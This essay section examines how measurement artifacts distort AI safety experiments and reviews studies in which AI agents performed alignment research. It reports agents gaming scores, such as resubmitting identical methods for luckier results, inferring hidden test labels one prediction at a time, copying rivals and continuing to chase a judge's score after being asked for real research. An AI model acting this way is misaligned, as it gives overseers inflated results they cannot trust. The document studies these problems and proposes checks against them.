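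A calculation illustrates why the missing rate matters. Suppose that 52% of papers carry an artifact, which is the broad and uncertain figure from Fei and colleagues. Let p be that share, d the reviewer's detection rate and f the share of sound papers that the reviewer wrongly flags. Among the papers that pass, the share with an artifact is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

For 1,000 papers and a false-alarm rate of 10%, this gives the following results.

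| Detection rate | Papers with an artifact that pass | Sound papers that pass | Share of passed papers with an artifact |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 5 | 432 | 1% |
| 80% | 104 | 432 | 19% |
| 30% | 364 | 432 | 46% |
| 10% | 468 | 432 | 52% |

If a reviewer catches 80% of the papers that contain an artifact, nearly one in five of the papers it passes still contains one. If it catches 30%, almost half do, which is only slightly less than before review. The reviewer in the last row flags 10% of papers whether or not they contain an artifact, so its approval gives no information about whether a paper has one.

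The same reviewer could belong in different rows for different errors. One who finds 80% of swapped digits might find only 10% of row limits, especially if they see only the manuscript. A reader who assumed the 80% applied to both would put the risk at 19% when it was 52%.

The result also depends on how common artifacts are. If only 20% of papers had one, 5% of the papers that passed review would have one if reviewers caught 80% of artifacts, and 16% would if reviewers caught 30%. The table may overstate the risk from data-source artifacts, because the 52% includes other kinds of problems too.

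Adding a second reviewer helps only if it catches artifacts that the first one misses. If two reviewers each detect 80% of artifacts independently, and a paper has to satisfy both, the share of passed papers with an artifact falls from 19% to 5%. The share stays at 19% if the second reviewer always reaches the same verdict as the first. The overlap among AI reviewers suggests a result between these two figures, although none of these studies measured that overlap for artifacts. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as a fresh count from the data source, would probably help more than asking another model to read the same paper.

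Researchers could directly measure how often reviewers catch truncated data. They could take studies whose data are known to be complete, repeat each data request with a row limit, and have an agent write a paper from each version. Reviewers would judge all the papers, some with the run records and some without. The detection rate would be the share of truncated studies they rejected because of the missing rows, and the false-alarm rate would be the share of complete studies they rejected for the same reason. Kaynar and colleagues have planted faults of this kind, but they tested the agents doing the work rather than the reviewers.

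## What this means for delegating alignment research to AI

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend and to measure how closely the systems' behavior matches that intent. In a typical experiment, a researcher changes a model's training or instructions, asks it many questions, and counts how often it lies, cheats or helps with something harmful.

The data in such an experiment are the model's answers. A program usually fetches them through an API and passes them to a second model, the judge, which labels each one. Both steps have defaults and limits, as other data services do. These settings can also change the data themselves, because a model's answer, unlike an earthquake, depends on the request.

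### Where artifacts enter an experiment on a model

One default to check is the temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) ran models through a simulated insider-trading scenario 300 times at each temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6. Repeated batches at the same temperature differed by only 3 to 10 percentage points. If an agent reached two models through services with different default temperatures, it could easily attribute the effect of temperature to the models' character.

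A low rate of harmful answers may also mean that the model was barely making sense. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models complied with harmful requests least often at temperature 1.0, in 3.0% of cases, and suggests that incoherent output may be the reason.

The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's question, can also affect the result. If a service adds one by default, the result describes the model together with that prompt. A file name can influence the answer too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of an agent that names a test for scheming "scheming_test.py". A model that can read the name may behave well because the name identifies the task as a test. Bowkis and colleagues think a human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake,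 so a reviewer might not look for it.

In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), length limits cut off 65% of answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 57% on a medical test. The judge usually gave the truncated answers low scores, so some questions looked harder than they were. The scoring program could not parse 12.4% of the smallest model's MMLU answers and 5.4% of the largest's, which exaggerated the gap between the two models. The paper recommends limits that cut off fewer than 5% of answers.

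*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) allowed judges 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a score, and some ran out before giving one. This did little harm, because fewer than 3% of verdicts failed and the failures were about equally common in the groups being compared. Failures that are much more common in one group could bias the comparison.

Error messages can be miscounted as good behavior by a model. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), a content filter on Microsoft's Azure service blocked a question about hunting a human before OpenAI's o4-mini could answer. The study labelled this a refusal, but also recorded that the filter caused it. Whether that label is right depends on whether the claim is about the model or the whole system. *BioDisclose* (2026) counts such blocks as safe outcomes because it measures the whole system that people use. It also reports them separately and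 repeats the analysis without them, which a claim about the model alone would require.

*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* describes the extreme case, in which a server rejected every request in a security test and the benchmark reported that 0% of attacks had succeeded. The paper proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs that measured nothing. It also found that much of one defence's apparent success came from agents doing nothing. On the agent that the defence seemed to help most, 69% of the attacks it stopped ended with the agent using no tools, which the benchmark counts as a failed attack.

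An AI judge sometimes refuses to score answers. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a Brazilian Portuguese model, used Claude to score the model's answers. Claude refused to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the answer was, so the safety average covered only four. The original report did not mention this.

The program that reads the verdicts can also introduce errors. If it looks for the word "harmful" and records everything else as "safe", it counts every unreadable verdict as safe. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found that 4.6% of about 28,800 verdicts were unreadable. Zhang excluded them and confirmed that handling them in other ways didn't change the main conclusions.

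The judge's instructions made a much larger difference. Zhang wrote 12 versions with the same definition of harm and had one judge use each version to grade the same answers. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge classified as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Nobody had labelled the answers by hand, so the study doesn't show which version was most accurate. An agent that tidied up the judge's instructions between two experiments could produce a large apparent improvement without changing the model.

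### A 30% reduction with no change in behavior

In a hypothetical example, an agent tests a training method meant to make a model more honest. The untreated and treated models each deceive in 20% of their 1,000 answers. But the treated model writes longer answers, and a length limit cuts off 300 of them. The scoring program counts all 300 as not deceptive.

| | Untreated model | Treated model |
|---|---:|---:|
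| Answers requested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answers cut off | 0 | 300 |
| Answers flagged as deceptive | 200 | 140 |
| Flagged, as a share of all answers | 20% | 14% |
| Flagged, as a share of complete answers | 20% | 20% |

The agent compares 14% with 20% and reports that the training reduced deception by 30%. The difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.0004), and every number matches the run records. Dropping the unscored answers changes the 14% to 140 of 700, or 20%, so the difference disappears.

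The size of the false effect has a simple explanation. If a model deceives at rate d, and the limit cuts off a share c of its answers regardless of their content, the measured rate is

d × (1 − c).

The apparent reduction therefore equals c for any value of d. Here c is 30%, so the 30% reduction the agent measured is the share of answers it lost.

Dropping the unscored answers gives the right result only if the cut-off answers are deceptive as often as the complete ones. Deceptive answers may be longer, and so cut off more often. If 90 of the 300 cut-off answers were deceptive, the program would flag only 110 of the 700 complete ones, or 15.7%, when the rate across all 1,000 is 20%. The correction would still leave a false reduction of 21%.

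*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports a range when verdicts are unreadable, first treating them as missing and then assuming the worst about all of them. In the example, these two assumptions give 20% and 44% for the treated model, while the agent's assumption that no fragment was deceptive gives 14%. These estimates differ too much for the data to establish a reduction.

The agent can resolve the question by requesting longer answers from both models. But it has to notice the problem first, which is easier if its code records why each answer ended. Many model APIs return this reason in a separate field, much as GitHub flags incomplete search results.

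### Anthropic's automated researchers

The AI company Anthropic has published two studies in which agents did alignment research on tasks with a numerical score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

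The score was the "performance gap recovered". If W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S the student's, and C the accuracy that the student reaches when it learns from correct labels, the score is

(S − W) / (C − W).

With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, for example, a student that reached 70% would score 0.5.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. They scored 0.97 after five days (800 agent-hours), at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. Because the agents were free to invent new methods, the comparison is better evidence of what they achieved than of how they rank against human inventors.

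The agents' score is probably higher than they would get on new data. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set, which is useful for choosing a method but not for measuring how well the chosen method works. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best-scoring one. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label.

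The agents' ideas worked less well outside the original task. The researchers tested two of them on mathematics and coding problems. The best idea worked on both, and the other only on mathematics. They then tried another of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the 0.5-point gain was within the noise. They suspect that they used the larger model poorly, so the result does not show that the idea fails at scale.

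Agents also learned to exploit artifacts of how the researchers had assembled the mathematics and coding data. In mathematics, the most frequent answer to a problem was often the correct one. In coding, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same model and which of those groups contained more correct solutions. Methods that relied on such patterns also did well on the separate test questions, which contained the same patterns. The researchers had tried to remove exploitable patterns beforehand but predicted none of the agents' tricks. They recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

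*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten problems, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours developing ways to train a small open model. Each benchmark score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. This helps guard against metrics that miss the intended problem. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to others.

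Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas.

They also point out that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of about 3 points, the highest score would be almost 8 points too high on average.

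New tests avoid this bias, and the methods did well on them. For all ten problems, the model trained with the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. If the training had no effect, that would happen about once in 1,000 attempts. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, a test in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior from another, the trained models did better for almost every problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged these conversations, so a blind spot in that model could affect both steps.

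The check for side effects was weak because it rejected a method only if the trained model's confidence interval on a general test fell entirely below the original model's. It would usually miss any drop smaller than 11 to 13 points. Instruction following declined in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every method passed. A model that follows instructions less well may also give more answers that a scorer cannot read, so the number of unscored answers matters.

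Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 answers, and checked that the answers showed the behavior in question. This would reveal many faulty labels and misunderstandings, but not the fault in the constructed example, where the answers become too long only after training. To catch that fault, someone also has to read the treated model's answers.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result.

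The team also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This result covers only the ten problems in the study. The paper's first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

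### When the score misses the point

Three case studies from August 2026 show how much the choice of score matters. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, gave research tasks to groups of four to six Claude agents. A run typically lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. A hidden test scored each submission, and the agents could see the ranking.

In one case, the agents had to teach a model invented groups of associated items, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could supply a missing member. The score rose steadily, and the researcher thought the run had gone well. The team then paused individual agents and asked what they were working on. One had abandoned its own work to copy a rival's, and another was optimising directly for the hidden test. A third had decided that the test was mostly noise and had submitted more than ten near-copies of one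 method.

These lapses did not ruin the run, but the rising score hid them. The agents' own accounts are also weak evidence, because an agent may give the answer it thinks the questioner wants, so the submissions are a better record.

Another task was to give a model a hidden behavior that would survive further training. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they built harder tests and used them to find a better method. Arcadia considers this the most successful of the three runs, although the official metric was useless. When the team repeated the run, the agents again noticed the problem and made their own tests.

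The remaining task had no clear measure of success. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading through the AI safety community, and an AI judge scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents had realised that the judge's scores varied by chance, so they kept resubmitting the same text. When the researchers asked them to do real research instead, they kept trying to get a higher score.

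A rerun with a different Claude model, more time and no such requests produced the same behavior and the same main piece of evidence, Claude's share of the changes to a popular testing program. The second run doesn't necessarily confirm the first, because related models given the same task, with the conclusion already in it, could have found the same argument for the same reason.

The three cases show that a rising score and a repeated result are both poor substitutes for reading the work. The cases come from one team and differ in many ways, so they are not enough to establish that a useless metric generally helps.

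### Two questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026) tested agents on questions that can't be answered with a single number. The researchers chose two unpublished papers, one on controlling language models' personas and one on detecting when new data differ from the data a model can handle. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, along with six days and $3,000 of model use. The original papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

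The personas paper received a 2 and the detection paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both reviewers praised the literature review and found the first hypotheses similar to their own. The agents then rejected those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and presented the failures as findings.

The agent tried six approaches to the detection question within 14 hours. When they failed, it argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The error resembles the data-artifact finding because the agent turned a true statement about six tests on its own data into a claim about every possible test.

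In its final review, the agent had correctly made the same criticism, writing that six failed statistics do "not establish no advantage". In 15 rounds of self-review, the agents never recommended acceptance. They responded to the reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, even though more than half of the budget for model use remained, enough to act on the criticism.

The agents did catch some errors. In five instances, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five. The researchers saw no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the papers look better.

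The graders may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Two papers are also a very small sample. A repeat of the detection task with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same faults, though it used data with real shifts. Both models are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may do better.

### How much to delegate

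Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical on problems where results can be scored. Their evidence and that of Chen and colleagues support this fairly well, provided someone tests the winning methods on data the agents have not used. Chen and colleagues put the cost of model use at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

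The philosopher Carlsmith, in an essay from April 2025, explains why this success may not extend to all alignment research. He distinguishes three kinds of work by how people can evaluate it:

- **"Number go up" work** has a clear metric, such as how often a model flatters its users.
- **Empirical research** needs judgment about what an experiment means, but new experiments can test that judgment.
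- **Conceptual research**, such as deciding which dangers matter or whether a safety argument holds, has no such test. People can only think about it and argue.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical work, because the sciences have a good record of evaluating it. He is more worried about conceptual work, where experts often keep disagreeing. An agent doing conceptual work may tell evaluators what they already believe, or find a way to earn their approval without doing the task. The evaluators may also not know what to think of the result.

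He adds that people judge work partly by how it came about. A researcher can often assume that a colleague was trying to get the right answer, but has less reason to assume this of an AI system, so more depends on inspecting the work itself. Even so, he thinks people should try hard to automate alignment research, starting with the empirical part. Agents could then run many experiments on evaluation methods, which would help with the conceptual part.

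The cut-off answers complicate this picture a little, because they produce a wrong number in the category that should be easiest to evaluate, where the metric is clear. But counting the unscored answers is enough to expose the problem, and no comparable check exists for a bad argument about which dangers matter.

Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that agents that aren't trying to mislead anyone could still produce a convincing assessment that a dangerous model is safe. Tasks that look clear-cut contain many small judgments, such as how to build a test or interpret a transcript, and training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. They do not test this argument empirically or estimate how much harder agents' errors are to find than people's.

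Their point about combining evidence applies to data artifacts. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same scoring program, and the only likely error is that the program counts cut-off answers as honest, the chance is 20%. Agents make shared errors more likely because they often use the same model, with the same training data and tendencies.

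Checking may therefore limit progress more than producing ideas does. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to become designing evaluations that agents can work towards without exploiting flaws in them. The volume of work to check is a problem in itself, since one person would need about 13 working weeks to read the 1,601 methods in the study by Chen and colleagues at 20 minutes each.

Nobody has to read them all, though. Carefully checking the ten winning methods would cover every result the study reports, and checking the shared scoring program would cover all 1,601 at once. Wen and colleagues also say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing their own. They expect verification to become harder if agents produce ideas that people cannot follow.

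For now, it is sensible to let agents search for methods while people choose the measures, inspect the scoring and decide what the results mean. Interpreting the results is the weak point. If a method lowers a deception score on several new benchmarks, we have some reason to trust it to lower such scores. That doesn't settle whether the model will be honest in use, and these studies give less reason to leave that question to an agent.

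### Which safeguards carry over

Most checks for missing rows and placeholder values need only small changes.

| Check in ordinary data work | Equivalent in an experiment on a model |
|---|---|
| Compare rows expected with rows received | Count the answers requested, completed, blocked and scored, separately for each model |
| Log the API defaults | Record the model version, temperature, system prompt, length limit and judge's instructions |
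| Read 20 random rows | Read 20 random answers from each model, including some that the judge called safe |
| Run a negative control | Train a model to write longer answers, with nothing about honesty, and see whether its deception score falls |
| Plant a known effect | Insert deceptive answers of different lengths before the length limit applies, and count how many the judge finds |

In the constructed example, 20 random answers from the treated model would include about six fragments. The chance of seeing none is less than 0.1%. The negative control would also work, because the length limit would lower the score of any model that learned to write more.

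Rerunning an experiment on a model is less informative than rerunning an analysis of a fixed table. At a temperature above 0, a model can give different answers to the same question, and a provider may update or withdraw the model. Fixing every setting makes the result repeatable but can hide a problem. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, runs with the same hash seed (a starting value for the program) gave identical verdicts. Changing the seed, which has nothing to do with security, reordered an agent's list of tools and altered up to 17% of that agent's verdicts. The research agent should therefore vary such settings and report the range of results.

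Independent rebuilds are harder too, because nobody else has kept a record of how often a model lies. A new team can write new questions and use another judge, which would avoid any error in the first team's scoring program. But when Zhang divided the work among three judge models, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47, though the instructions also differed). People have to label some answers by hand to find out which judge is most accurate.

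Held-out tests lose value as agents use them. Each score an agent sees helps it choose the next method, as the weak-to-strong study found. The final test should therefore stay unused until the agent has chosen one method. Its questions should also come from a different source than the practice data, because otherwise they may contain the same artifacts.

All of these checks assume honest mistakes, and an agent that set out to deceive its overseers could work around many of them.

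The chance to correct mistakes after publication is the safeguard that carries over least well to alignment research. Karraker and Latham could retract their divorce study within months. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment research may not get this chance, because the mistake may come to light only after a company has released a dangerous model. So a false 30% reduction has to be caught before anyone relies on it.
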